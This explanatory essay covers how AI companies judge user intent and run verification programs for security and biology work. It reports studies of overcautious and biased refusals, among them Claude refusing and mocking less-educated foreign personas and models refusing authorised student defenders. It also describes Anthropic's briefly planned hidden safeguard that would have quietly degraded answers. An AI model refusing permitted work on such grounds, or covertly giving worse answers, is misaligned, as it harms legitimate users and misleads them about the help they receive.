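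Topic screening doesn't label the virologist dangerous, so she has no label to contest. Proving that she is harmless wouldn't help, because Anthropic already considers that likely and the rule applies anyway. She can ask Anthropic to change the rule or to exempt her. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November version of Fable still had strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and organizations that needed more access could apply for Mythos. To grant an exemption, Anthropic has to judge the applicant, which topic screening was supposed to make unnecessary.

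### Distillation and the hidden safeguard

A request that Anthropic flags as distillation may be harmless in itself. Someone copying a model might ask it thousands of ordinary questions about algebra or law and train another model on the answers. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to train competing models this way in authoritarian countries, and that a copy could lack adequate safeguards.

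That is a real safety concern, but Anthropic would also lose customers to a good copy. Its terms of service forbid using Claude to develop competing models. A rule meant only for safety could exempt a competitor with equally strong safeguards.

The category for frontier model development raised the same suspicion, and at first Anthropic planned to hide it from users. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes the original system card of June 9, which said these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic could make the answer less useful by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or making small changes to the model itself. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The launch announcement did not mention any of this.

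*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that AI researchers found the passage within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy appalling. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its top model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* interprets the policy as a sign that Anthropic feared rivals, especially in China, and reports that critics worried about the effect on academic research.

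Anthropic reversed the policy almost at once. On June 10 it apologized and said it would make the safeguard visible, and on June 11 it revised the system card. Requests about frontier model development now fall back to an Opus model, as requests on the other topics do. In the revised card, Anthropic says it is concerned about speeding up developers who may lack comparable safeguards. The card's table of contents still labels the original version "competitive use safeguards".

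Anthropic gave a technical reason for secrecy, which Willison quotes from the company's account for developers. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. A hidden one can have a narrower target and produce very few false positives. When Anthropic gave up the secrecy, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

The drawback of hiding a safeguard is that this also makes its mistakes harder to notice. A harmless researcher who received deliberately weakened advice would probably have blamed the model or the idea and had no reason to complain to Anthropic, so the company would have had little chance of learning from users that its classifier was less accurate than it believed. The researcher might also have wasted weeks on the bad advice, whereas someone who sees a fallback notice can switch to another model straight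 away.

### Judging the answer instead

OpenAI had taken a different approach in August 2025, when it trained GPT-5 to give what it calls safe completions. Under the earlier method, a model learned to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either answer it fully or refuse. The newer method grades the answer. It penalizes answers that break OpenAI's safety rules, more heavily for more serious violations, and rewards safe answers for being helpful. A refusal can also earn some reward if it gives a reason and offers a safe alternative.

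This makes the user's motive matter much less. In OpenAI's fireworks example, GPT-5 did not have to decide whether the user was a hobbyist or a bomber, because the exact figures could be dangerous in either case. Similarly, a model can give a biologist a general explanation even if it leaves out a laboratory procedure. Anthropic's classifiers check both users' requests and Fable 5's responses, so the two companies' methods overlap.

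Safe completions work less well when the useful part of an answer is also the dangerous part, as with the React attack code. Offering everyone a harmless substitute avoids accusing anyone, but a company can't use the substitute to test its repair. Somebody also has to decide how much detail is too much, and the CyberDualEval experts often disagreed about how close a piece of code was to a usable attack.

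A partial answer also has to make clear that something is missing. Otherwise it misleads the user much as Fable 5 would have misled the researchers, even if the motive for leaving something out is better.

OpenAI nevertheless went on to vet users for security work. For requests like the React one, it still needed to know who was asking, even though it judged the answer.

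## Experiments on how models read a user's intent

Companies would have less need to vet users if models could tell from a conversation what people meant to do. Researchers have tested parts of this ability by keeping the task the same and changing either the user's stated purpose or who the user seems to be. Models respond to stated purposes, though unreliably, and some also respond to details such as the user's schooling or favorite football team. None of these experiments tests whether a model can detect a purpose the user hides.

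### The same task with a different purpose

In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a test around 115 tasks. Each task has a benign request, a malicious one and an ambiguous "dual-use" one that could come from either kind of user. The three requests match as closely as possible in subject, difficulty and detail, so a model can't do well just by reacting to an alarming topic. With four rewordings of every dual-use request, the test contains 805 prompts. They cover seven kinds of harm, from fraud to dangerous chemicals, and six kinds of help, such as explaining, planning and troubleshooting.

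The researchers gave the prompts to 20 models. Another model graded each answer as safe or unsafe and rated how well it did the task. They combined the grades into four main measures:

- Mean Safety is the share of answers that are safe.
- Triplet Safety is the share of tasks on which a model answers all three versions safely.
- Mean Utility is the average helpfulness of the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, with every unsafe answer counting as 0.
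- Worst-Case Utility takes the lower of the benign and dual-use scores on each task, then averages these across tasks.

A model that answers safely 90% of the time could have a Triplet Safety from 70% to 90%, depending on whether its mistakes fall on different tasks or the same ones. A model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score and almost no utility.

The best model, GPT-5.4, reached a Mean Utility of 0.56, and the average was 0.42. These scores are low partly because a malicious request seldom has an answer that is both safe and helpful. Worst-Case Utility leaves those requests out, but it still averaged only 0.44. Models lost utility on dual-use requests mainly by giving unsafe answers, rather than by being too cautious. When they answered both the benign and the dual-use version safely, their helpfulness fell by only 0.04 between the two.

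Small changes in wording also mattered. On average, models answered every wording of a dual-use request safely in 53% of cases and every wording unsafely in 21%. In the remaining 25%, they answered some wordings safely and others unsafely, although the meaning was the same. Chance may explain part of this, because most of these models can give different answers to the same prompt.

OpenAI's safe completions often replace exact instructions with general information. In this test, general answers to dual-use requests were unsafe at least as often as direct ones.

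| Response to a dual-use request | Share of responses | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| General answer on the original topic | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the task | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 22% | 52% |

A general answer can still reveal a weak point or explain why a method works. Models may also have given general answers to the riskiest requests, which would make general answers look worse than they are.

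The researchers then asked each model what kind of response would be appropriate for the dual-use requests it had answered unsafely. Some models often recommended an unrestricted answer, so they had missed the risk. GPT-5.4 more often recommended a limited answer or a refusal, even though it had answered those requests unsafely. Better recognition of risk would therefore correct only some of the errors.

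The test uses single, invented messages. Its grader was least reliable on ambiguous cases. On a harm scale from 0 to 3, the grader's scores for dual-use answers differed from the human average by 0.78, compared with 0.56 for a typical human annotator. The large differences between kinds of answer are more trustworthy than the small differences between models.

### What a stated purpose is worth

The benign and malicious prompts in OpenSafeIntent make their purpose clear, but many real requests don't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a message can reveal:

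Odds that the user is dangerous after the message = odds before it × (chance that a dangerous user writes it ÷ chance that a harmless user writes it)

If attackers and defenders are equally likely to send a request for attack code, the fraction is 1 and the request doesn't change the odds that its sender is an attacker. A more capable model can't do better, because the message doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two groups apart.

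Models can still react to differences in wording that reveal little about intent. OpenAI found that its older model o3 answered the fireworks question in full but refused a more suspicious-sounding version that asked for the same information. The company also acknowledges that labeling a prompt's intent can be subjective, and that its classifier tends to label some arguably dual-use prompts as malicious.

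A stated purpose is evidence of harmless intent only if harmless users give it more often than dangerous ones. Suppose 40% of harmless users with a security question say they have permission, and 20% of dangerous users falsely say the same. The statement then halves the odds that a user is dangerous. If dangerous users start saying it just as often, it no longer helps distinguish the two groups, and harmless users who depend on it lose their only evidence.

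Some models have treated a true statement of permission as a warning sign. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,390 prompts from a competition in which American students defend computer networks against professional attackers. All the students had permission, but the three models studied refused 12.2% of their requests. The models refused prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as prompts without them. They refused 21.8% of requests when students mentioned their permission or the competition, and 11.6% when students didn't.

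Students may have mentioned their permission mainly when asking for something sensitive, which would explain part of that gap. The researchers therefore resubmitted the refused prompts without the statements, and the refusal rate for those tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some might have succeeded on a second attempt even with the statements. The models also date from 2024, and since every user was a defender, the study can't show whether attackers make such claims even more often.

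Newer models give more weight to an innocent explanation. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 398 harmful-sounding requests with a harmless purpose and listed the facts a user with that purpose would need, about 18 on average. The 14 models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, supplied between 10.5% and 37.6% of these facts when they saw only the request, and between 25.1% and 72.1% when the user explained the purpose at the start. The models could therefore supply more facts than they did without an explanation. The improvement shows that models act on explanations, but because every simulated user was honest, it doesn't show that they can detect false ones.

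### Who the user seems to be

Models may also draw conclusions from who is asking. Researchers test for this in much the same way that Loring and Powell tested psychiatrists for racial bias in 1988.

For *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024), Li, Chen and Saphra sent more than 225,000 requests to GPT-3.5, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT. Each conversation began with a short biography of an invented user, who then asked for forbidden information or for arguments on one side of a political issue. The researchers kept only requests that the model refused for some users and answered for others.

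GPT-3.5 was more likely to refuse a request that seemed to conflict with the user's politics. It refused 44% of right-leaning requests from conservative personas and 76% of those from liberal personas. For left-leaning requests, it refused 68% from conservatives and 40% from liberals. Stated politics made no significant difference to how often it refused requests for forbidden information.

On those requests, GPT-3.5 refused young, female and Asian American personas more often than others. This evidence is weaker, because each group had only five biographies, all written by GPT-3.5. Refusals of forbidden information also differed significantly between two sets of biographies for the same racial group, so some of the apparent demographic differences could come from other details in the biographies.

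The model also refused fans of the Los Angeles Chargers, an American football team, more than fans of any other team. It refused them 5% more than Philadelphia Eagles fans on requests for forbidden information, 7% more on right-leaning requests and 10% more on left-leaning ones. The Chargers' top rank may be due to chance, since the experiment compared 32 teams with only five biographies each. But supporting the Chargers isn't evidence of whether someone is dangerous, so if the effect is real, the model is making a mistake.

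In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user biographies before 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, varying the user's education, command of English and country of origin. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of questions from less-educated foreign users who were not native English speakers, compared with 3.6% of questions without a biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused these users no more often than users without a biography.

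When Claude refused less-educated users, it used condescending or mocking language about 44% of the time. It also declined to answer questions on topics such as nuclear power, anatomy and weapons for less-educated users from Iran or Russia, though it answered the same questions correctly for others. In some of these refusals, Claude expressed doubt that the user would understand the answer, so they don't necessarily show that it considered the user dangerous, but the user still went without the answer. The user biographies were partly caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect.

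*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study in which Maarten Sap and colleagues tested hate speech classifiers. The classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Part of the problem came from the people who had labeled the training examples. Annotators called fewer of the tweets offensive when the researchers told them which dialect a tweet was probably in.

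That study covered offensive language, not dangerous intent, and its classifiers are now old. But *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that a widely used toxicity classifier still gave text in African American English an average score 1.8 times as high as text in standard American English. How many harmless messages this would block depends on the company's cutoff score.

### Newer tests of identity

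Nobody appears to have published a repeat of either 2024 persona study on the leading commercial models of late 2026. The closest follow-up, *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), tested two small open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B. The models had to complete sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts stated the user's identity, and others suggested it through dialect.

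Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user described as Black than one described as white. It was slightly less likely to refuse a user described as Singaporean, and Qwen never refused anyone. However, only 38 of the 1,743 replies counted as refusals were outright refusals, and the white persona received more of those than any other. The rest were evasive replies, such as asking for the full prompt. Gemma was less helpful to the Black persona, but this is weak evidence that it was more suspicious.

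Dialect had much less effect than a stated identity. Gemma gave 630 evasive replies when a biography described the user as Black. Without a biography, it gave 116 such replies to prompts in African American English and 95 to prompts in standard English.

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tested 34 open-weight models and found that they gave worse answers to less fluent English prompts, but the study didn't measure refusals. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025) compares how safely models respond to requests for illegal help from users of different ethnic and religious groups in China and the United States. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) instead varies the group that a harmful request targets. It found the highest refusal rates for requests targeting Jews and Muslims.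 This finding is about which groups models protect, so it doesn't show which users they distrust.

None of the persona studies can show that identity made a model's judgments more accurate, because invented users have no real intentions. Knowing a user's country would help very little even if attackers were more common in some countries than in others. If one user in a million were planning an attack, and the rate in one country were ten times as high, 99,999 of every 100,000 users from that country would still be harmless. A model that refused all of them would discriminate against a whole nationality and still be almost unable to identify the dangerous users.

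### How users react to refusals

If models often misjudge motives, companies could try to make refusals less unpleasant for people who receive them by mistake. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Let Them Down Easy!* with 480 participants, who gave 3,840 ratings. The researchers showed participants neutral requests, such as one for classic jokes, and told them to imagine either a harmless or a malicious reason for asking. Participants then read a response, which could be a full answer, a vague partial answer, a suggestion of another topic, or a refusal with or without an explanation.

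The imagined motive had a negligible effect on the ratings overall. Participants cared far more about the kind of response and whether it matched what they expected. They liked full answers best, even when playing someone malicious, so a company can't use user satisfaction to judge which requests are safe to answer. Their second choice was the partial answer, which reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

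The study concludes that companies should focus on writing better refusals instead of detecting intent. But when the researchers looked at how motive and response interacted, people playing malicious users reacted worse to refusals than people playing harmless ones. The study also acknowledges that detecting intent accurately would still help companies refuse the right users. The participants were Americans playing a role, and someone who urgently needs an answer may care less about a polite tone.

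Another drawback of the preferred partial answer is that, as the study defines it, it appears cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete. Users may like it partly because they don't realize they have been refused. A company could keep most of the benefit by giving the same general information and saying that it has left something out, but the study didn't test that version.

### Longer histories

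A company can get better evidence by looking at more than one message, as OpenAI does when it screens for planned violence. If a user has a one-in-a-million chance of being an attacker, raising that chance to about even takes evidence a million times likelier to come from an attacker than from a harmless user. A single message rarely provides that, but six independent clues would if each were ten times likelier to come from an attacker.

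Longer conversations also give honest users more chances to explain themselves. In the 2026 study by Zheng and colleagues, models supplied 37% to 75% of the facts users needed when they explained their purpose during a longer conversation. Thirteen of the 14 models supplied more of these facts this way than when users gave their purpose at the start. More replies leave more room for facts, but the models supplied only 15% to 50% when users didn't explain their purpose at all.

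These longer conversations were also more likely to contain at least one harmful answer, by about 4 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 56 for Qwen3-Next-80B. They gave the models more chances to produce one, so the explanations may not have caused the whole increase. Still, the difference between the two models suggests that a company can respond to honest explanations without giving up most of its caution.

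Clues in a real user's history are seldom independent. A novelist who spends months on a book about a poisoning may ask thirty alarming questions, all for the same innocent reason. A system that treated each question as separate evidence would assign a higher probability of dangerous intent after each one, even though the novelist has none. The same could happen to a security student studying malware, or to someone who is frightened by violent thoughts and keeps returning to them.

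*Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in conversations about mental health, describes a user who relied on ChatGPT for emotional support and spiritual guidance. When the user brought up ritual uses of a prayer, ChatGPT replied, "I can't break curses for you." Clinicians in the study said they would ask what a person was looking for before deciding how to respond. A model can ask too, and this would often clear up an innocent misunderstanding, but the model can't check whether the answer is true.

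Participants in that study also worried about how much privacy they would have to give up for a model to understand them better. Stored conversations can include what users say about their health, beliefs and families. Li et al. and Poole-Dayan et al. both warn about ChatGPT's memory feature, which carries personal details from one conversation to the next. A record that helps a model understand a request can also reveal the user's schooling, nationality and politics, which affected refusals in their experiments.

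A company could protect most users' privacy by examining someone's history only after a current message raises a specific concern. The people who still lost their privacy would mostly be novelists, researchers and distressed users whose harmless messages had raised the concern.

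## Verification programs for security and biology work

In a verification program, users give a company evidence about themselves, and in return the company loosens the restrictions on their later requests. OpenAI and Anthropic run such programs for security work and have started smaller ones for biology. They changed the rules for security work several times during 2026, mainly by adding levels of access and tightening login requirements.

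### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, 2026, alongside a programming model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Automated monitors looked for signs of hacking and sent risky traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for developers, users whose accounts had lost the newer model could get it back by verifying their identity on a website. OpenAI hoped that very few people would need to, and planned to move from judging whole accounts to judging single requests in most cases. It still prohibited verified users from stealing data, creating or spreading malware, and doing destructive or unauthorized testing.

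In April OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive variant for vetted users, and said it would admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. The February version of the program relied on automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the company has since added higher tiers for people willing to give further proof that they are defenders.

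By July, individuals had to pass a check run by Persona, an outside identity company. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* says the check included a government ID, customer checks like those at banks, and other signals such as the condition of the user's device. From September 1, individual members also needed a physical security key, a small device that holds a login credential and is very hard to copy or steal remotely. Members without one returned to ordinary access.

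By then, OpenAI was calling the program Daybreak and had divided it into two levels, Blue and Red. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and must be at least 18. At the end of November, Blue reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and several older models, but it gave individuals no extra help from the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity broadly, and says that buying its services does not guarantee approval.

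### Anthropic's tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had one level of access until October 2026, when the company divided it into three. The table shows both companies' levels that autumn.

| Level | Who can apply | Main work it allows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking that fixes work |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Authorized attack testing and controlled research on software flaws |
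| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether reported flaws are real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing and writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users | Attack testing of systems such as power grids and bank transfer networks |

At every level, Anthropic bans mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that take services offline, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Approval applies only to cybersecurity, so a penetration tester who asks about biological viruses faces the same biology safeguards as everyone else.

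Applicants for Red Team Access must attest that they run background checks on staff, use company-controlled devices and limit outgoing network traffic. For Defense Access, Anthropic has so far required multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and new access keys at least every seven days. From December 15, the login method must also resist phishing, and long-lived access keys will no longer work. By default, members must let Anthropic store their conversations and let its staff review those its automated systems flag.

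### Programs for biologists

Biologists have had fewer ways past the default block. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the company grants access to select institutions that already have service agreements with it, after reviewing their biosafety and security controls.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program came after its security program. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered a subscription plan to principal investigators (the senior scientists who run laboratories) at academic and nonprofit institutions. The plan did not unblock professional biology on Fable. In September, Anthropic announced a program, developed with the US government, to provide access to the advanced biology abilities of Mythos 5.1. It said it expected to open enrollment to scientists soon.

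### One researcher's applications

Suppose Ana, an independent researcher in Portugal, applies to both security programs on December 1, 2026. She earns her income from bug bounties and from testing the networks of small local businesses. She thinks she has found a serious flaw in a file-sharing program and wants to prove it to the company that makes the program.

She starts with Anthropic, which requires a paid plan. In its online portal, she verifies as an individual with her passport and a selfie, describes her work, and accepts the terms. She can't edit the application after submitting it. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, and if it approves her, Defense Access turns on automatically.

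Defense Access covers independent bounty hunting and checking whether a flaw is real, but writing exploits falls under Red Team Access. Ana can't easily separate the two tasks, because writing code that exploits the flaw is the most convincing way to show it is real. Claude may therefore block part of a job that her tier appears to allow, and Anthropic warns approved users to expect some mistaken blocks.

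Her work for local businesses is a bigger problem because it is penetration testing, which requires Red Team Access, and individuals can't apply for that. She could register a company. A testing firm can qualify with one proof in its own name, such as a recent credit for finding a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. Without that, it needs at least a year of registration and two certified testers, among other things, which rules out a new company with one employee. Even an approved firm needs separate permission to use Claude for its clients.

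At OpenAI, Ana passes the Persona check, buys a security key and gets Daybreak Blue. It is off by default, so she has to switch it on before a request. GPT-6 Sol then helps her more readily with defensive work, but GPT-6.2 Astra responds to her as it would to any other customer.

If Anthropic rejects an applicant, she can apply again after seven days with better evidence. Under its August rules, OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals, and its support staff could not override or explain a result.

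### When a genuine identity isn't enough

That policy had already frustrated at least one applicant. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher at a large company reports that Persona confirmed his or her identity but OpenAI still refused access. The error message suggested contacting support, which could neither diagnose nor escalate the problem. The researcher tried four or five more times. Anthropic's program had approved the researcher instantly, and OpenAI had approved a colleague on the same team after a few attempts on different devices.

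The researcher suspected that first applying through the form for organizations had triggered a software bug, though OpenAI may have had another reason that it didn't disclose. One complaint can't show how often verification fails, since people who pass have little reason to post about it. But an automated check can leave someone unable to correct a mistake, and this researcher didn't know whether to offer more evidence, use another device or give up.

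In August, OpenAI apologized to some individuals who had lost access to Daybreak Blue when the company corrected a technical fault in its verification process. It invited them to reapply under the current eligibility rules but didn't guarantee that they would regain access. Someone who had planned a month's work around those tools could lose them without having broken any rule.

These systems have also affected programmers who weren't doing security work. In early 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its monitors might flag legitimate activity, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, and reroute it to GPT-5.2. It asked users to report mistakes, but the advertised way to regain access to the better model was to verify their identity. A programmer might therefore have had to submit a passport because a classifier had wrongly flagged ordinary code.

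### What credentials prove

A passport check connects an account to a real person, and a security key makes it more likely that the same person is still using the account. This would have helped against the attacker who used a stolen access key for about three weeks. If the owner had replaced access keys every seven days, the stolen one would have stopped working much sooner.

Verification also gives a company more power over someone who breaks the rules. A banned member of a verification program needs another identity that passes the checks in order to rejoin. If the misuse is a crime, the company may be able to tell the police who did it. Most people who plan a crime such as breaking into a hospital's computers would also be reluctant to submit a photo of themselves with their passport.

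For that reason, an application can be weak evidence of good intent. Suppose one in 10,000 people seeking help with exploits is an attacker, and that half of the honest people but only 5% of the attackers are willing to apply. About one in 100,000 applicants would then be an attacker. Checking a passport doesn't establish motive. The share of attackers falls only because they are more likely to stay away, so the improvement disappears if they can easily buy or borrow other people's identities.

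Being identified is also less of a deterrent to a criminal whose own government ignores foreign police requests. A government that wants its hackers to have access can give them genuine documents, a registered company and a plausible employment history.

Even an unverified statement of purpose gives the AI company something to compare with the user's later activity. If Ana says she studies file-sharing software and then spends a week probing a water company's control systems, a reviewer has a specific reason to ask her for proof of the water company's permission.

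### Matching credentials to risk categories

The academic proposal closest to these programs predates both. In May 2025, Wybitul suggested dividing a model's answers into risk categories, such as advanced virology, and publishing the credentials required for each. A classifier would check each answer as the model produced it. If the answer fell into a restricted category, the system would look up whether the user held the right credentials.

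The first version would have only two categories. Everyday questions and general programming would require no verification. Advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity would require an email address from a recognized institution and confirmation from someone authorized to speak for it. Outside companies that already verify identities would do the checking.

If an answer clearly belonged to a restricted category, the system would refuse an unverified user and explain which credential was missing. In borderline cases, the model would continue, but the system would keep a more detailed log for later review. Verified users would get their answers without interruption, also with a log. The system would still refuse clearly harmful requests from everyone.

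Requiring a credential for whole subjects, such as advanced virology, could stop someone from breaking a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts. A question about how antibodies recognize the surface of a virus looks innocent, but it would still count as advanced virology and require a credential. The drawback is that a curious student who asks the same question would need one too.

Wybitul also proposes a new kind of classifier. Companies often use a smaller model to monitor a larger one, but the smaller model may fail to interpret some of the larger one's output. Developers would instead train a small section of the main model only on material from the restricted category, so that the model came to rely on this section whenever it needed that knowledge. Activating the section would trigger the credential check. When Wybitul proposed this, nobody had shown that it works in large models.

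Like the proposal, the companies' programs use different permissions for different subjects. They differ from it most in what they count as a credential. Anthropic and OpenAI accept individuals without an employer for their lowest security levels, whereas Wybitul would require institutional affiliation for all high-risk work. An institution can confirm that someone works there and may notice if that person starts behaving strangely, but it can't confirm what the person intends to do with the knowledge.

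### The insider problem

Bruce Ivins would have passed almost any check of this kind. He was a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for about two decades at the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. In September and October 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others became ill. Ivins helped the government analyze the spores.

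Investigators later used genetic features to trace the mailed anthrax spores to a flask in Bruce Ivins's charge. They also pointed to his unusual late-night hours in the laboratory shortly before the mailings. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to charge him. In 2010 the Justice Department and the FBI closed the case, concluding that he had acted alone.

No jury heard the evidence, and parts of it are disputed. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it. More than a hundred other people had access to the flask or samples from it. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in how the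 FBI had validated its genetic tests. Some of Ivins's colleagues doubted that he could have produced the dried powder in his laboratory without anyone noticing.

The case is relevant to insider risk even if Ivins was innocent. If the spores came from his flask, the sender probably had access to it or got spores from someone who did. Nearly everyone with access had a legitimate reason to handle anthrax, so checking credentials would have narrowed the search to this group without identifying who in it was dangerous.

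The investigation also produced a serious false positive. For years the FBI focused on Steven Hatfill, a scientist who had worked at the same institute. The government eventually cleared him and agreed to pay him about $5.8 million. His expertise had made him a plausible suspect, but it would also have helped him qualify for a verification program.

A panel of behavioral experts that reviewed Ivins's psychiatric records after his death concluded that his history should have disqualified him from a security clearance. The experts already knew whom the FBI blamed, which makes warning signs easier to find. Suppose 10,000 scientists work with dangerous germs, one of them would use the germs to kill, and 1,500 have a psychiatric history that would worry a reviewer. Excluding all 1,500 would remove at least 1,499 harmless scientists, and the dangerous one might not be in that group. Other scientists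 would also learn to avoid psychiatric treatment.

In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) counts five such cases and notes that no law required Anthropic to intervene. Research that could support a weapon may have a legitimate purpose, so the cases don't establish that the scientists meant harm. But checking their qualifications would have been a poor way to find them, because such a check is designed to confirm relevant expertise.

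Records of what approved users do are more useful against insiders. Anthropic's security program has some of the right features, including stored conversations, a cap on users at its higher levels and, for in-house attack testers, confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. But a careful insider can still stay within the approved work and misuse what they learn from it.

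### People without credentials

Many capable people in security work have no formal position. A 17-year-old who finds flaws in websites can't join Daybreak at any level. A hobbyist who maintains widely used free software can apply to Anthropic, which explicitly admits such people, but needs a paid plan and an acceptable photo ID. A bank can easily afford a subscription and a security key, but they are expensive for a student in a country with low wages.

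Verification is more restrictive for biology than for security work because most routes require an institution. An amateur who studies bacteria at home has no principal investigator to vouch for the work. A graduate student can join Anthropic's plan for scientists only if the head of the laboratory signs up first. Requiring an institution is more justified in biology than in security work because a laboratory's safety procedures matter when someone is handling dangerous organisms, though they matter much less when someone wants to understand a published paper.

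A user's country can also rule them out. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in Iran, so an engineer protecting an Iranian hospital can't apply. Where Anthropic operates, it may turn down an organization because of the organization's legal environment. Anthropic considers whether someone could pass on the capabilities and whether anyone could compel the organization to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

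This is a more defensible use of nationality than treating people from a country as likely attackers, because an honest company might have no lawful way to refuse an order from its own government. But its engineers are excluded either way, even if they can prove their own honesty. They then have to defend their country's hospitals and banks with weaker tools, against attackers who don't need to apply to a verification program.

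Wybitul acknowledges that unequal access is a drawback of checking credentials. Publishing the requirements in advance would help people who can meet them with some effort. Others would need different evidence, such as a reference from an open-source project or a record of responsibly reported security flaws. A teenager can earn both without an employer, although checking them takes longer than scanning a passport.

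### What open-weight models change

People excluded from these programs can use open-weight models instead, and so can attackers. Rescorla (2026) argues in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that this makes preventing misuse by sophisticated users impractical. He considers safeguards on hosted models modestly effective and advises governments to focus on limiting the damage from misuse.

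Comparable open models follow the best closed ones after a short delay. Rescorla estimates that the leading Chinese models, the best of which are open-weight, have historically lagged by around six months to a year, and says the newest are already competitive on some tasks. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

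If that gap holds, verification can keep a new hacking ability from an attacker for about half a year. That delay is useful because a company with early access can find and repair flaws in its software before attackers get a model that finds the same ones, and the repairs last after the gap has closed. OpenAI gave a similar reason for its program in February, when it predicted that capable open-weight models would soon be widely available and said it wanted defenders to have its best tools first. The benefit depends on how quickly defenders act. A flaw that the software's maker fixed in March is still dangerous in September if a hospital hasn't installed the update. Rescorla thinks AI currently favors attackers in security and may continue to do so for some time.

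Many attackers also aren't as sophisticated as the objection assumes. The extortionist of 2025 used Claude Code even though open-weight models were available. Running the most capable open models takes specialized hardware or the money to rent it. Some criminals will settle for a weaker tool or make mistakes that expose them. Verification can stop or expose these people even if it doesn't stop an intelligence service.

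The same delay gives less protection in biology. Six months is long enough to repair many computer systems but usually too short to develop, test and distribute a vaccine. Keeping a dangerous ability out of reach for those months may still be justified, because a single attack could kill so many people, but defenders are much less likely to neutralize it before an open-weight model makes it available to everyone.

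Once an open model can do the same work as an older closed one, restricting the closed model mainly inconveniences honest users and the least capable attackers. A company could then relax its requirements for the older model and keep strict ones for abilities that are still new. Whatever OpenAI's reasons, Daybreak Blue fits this pattern, because it gives vetted individuals more help from GPT-6 Sol and its predecessors than from the models OpenAI released in November.

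## OpenAI's violence screening and how danger categories widen

OpenAI has to judge from what ChatGPT users write whether they are planning a shooting, because a passport or professional certificate can't show that. It then has to decide whom to ban and whom to report to the police. It has widened its rules for these decisions since February 2026, when a teenager whose account it had banned killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

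### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account. She had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. Human reviewers examined the account, and about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert Canadian police.

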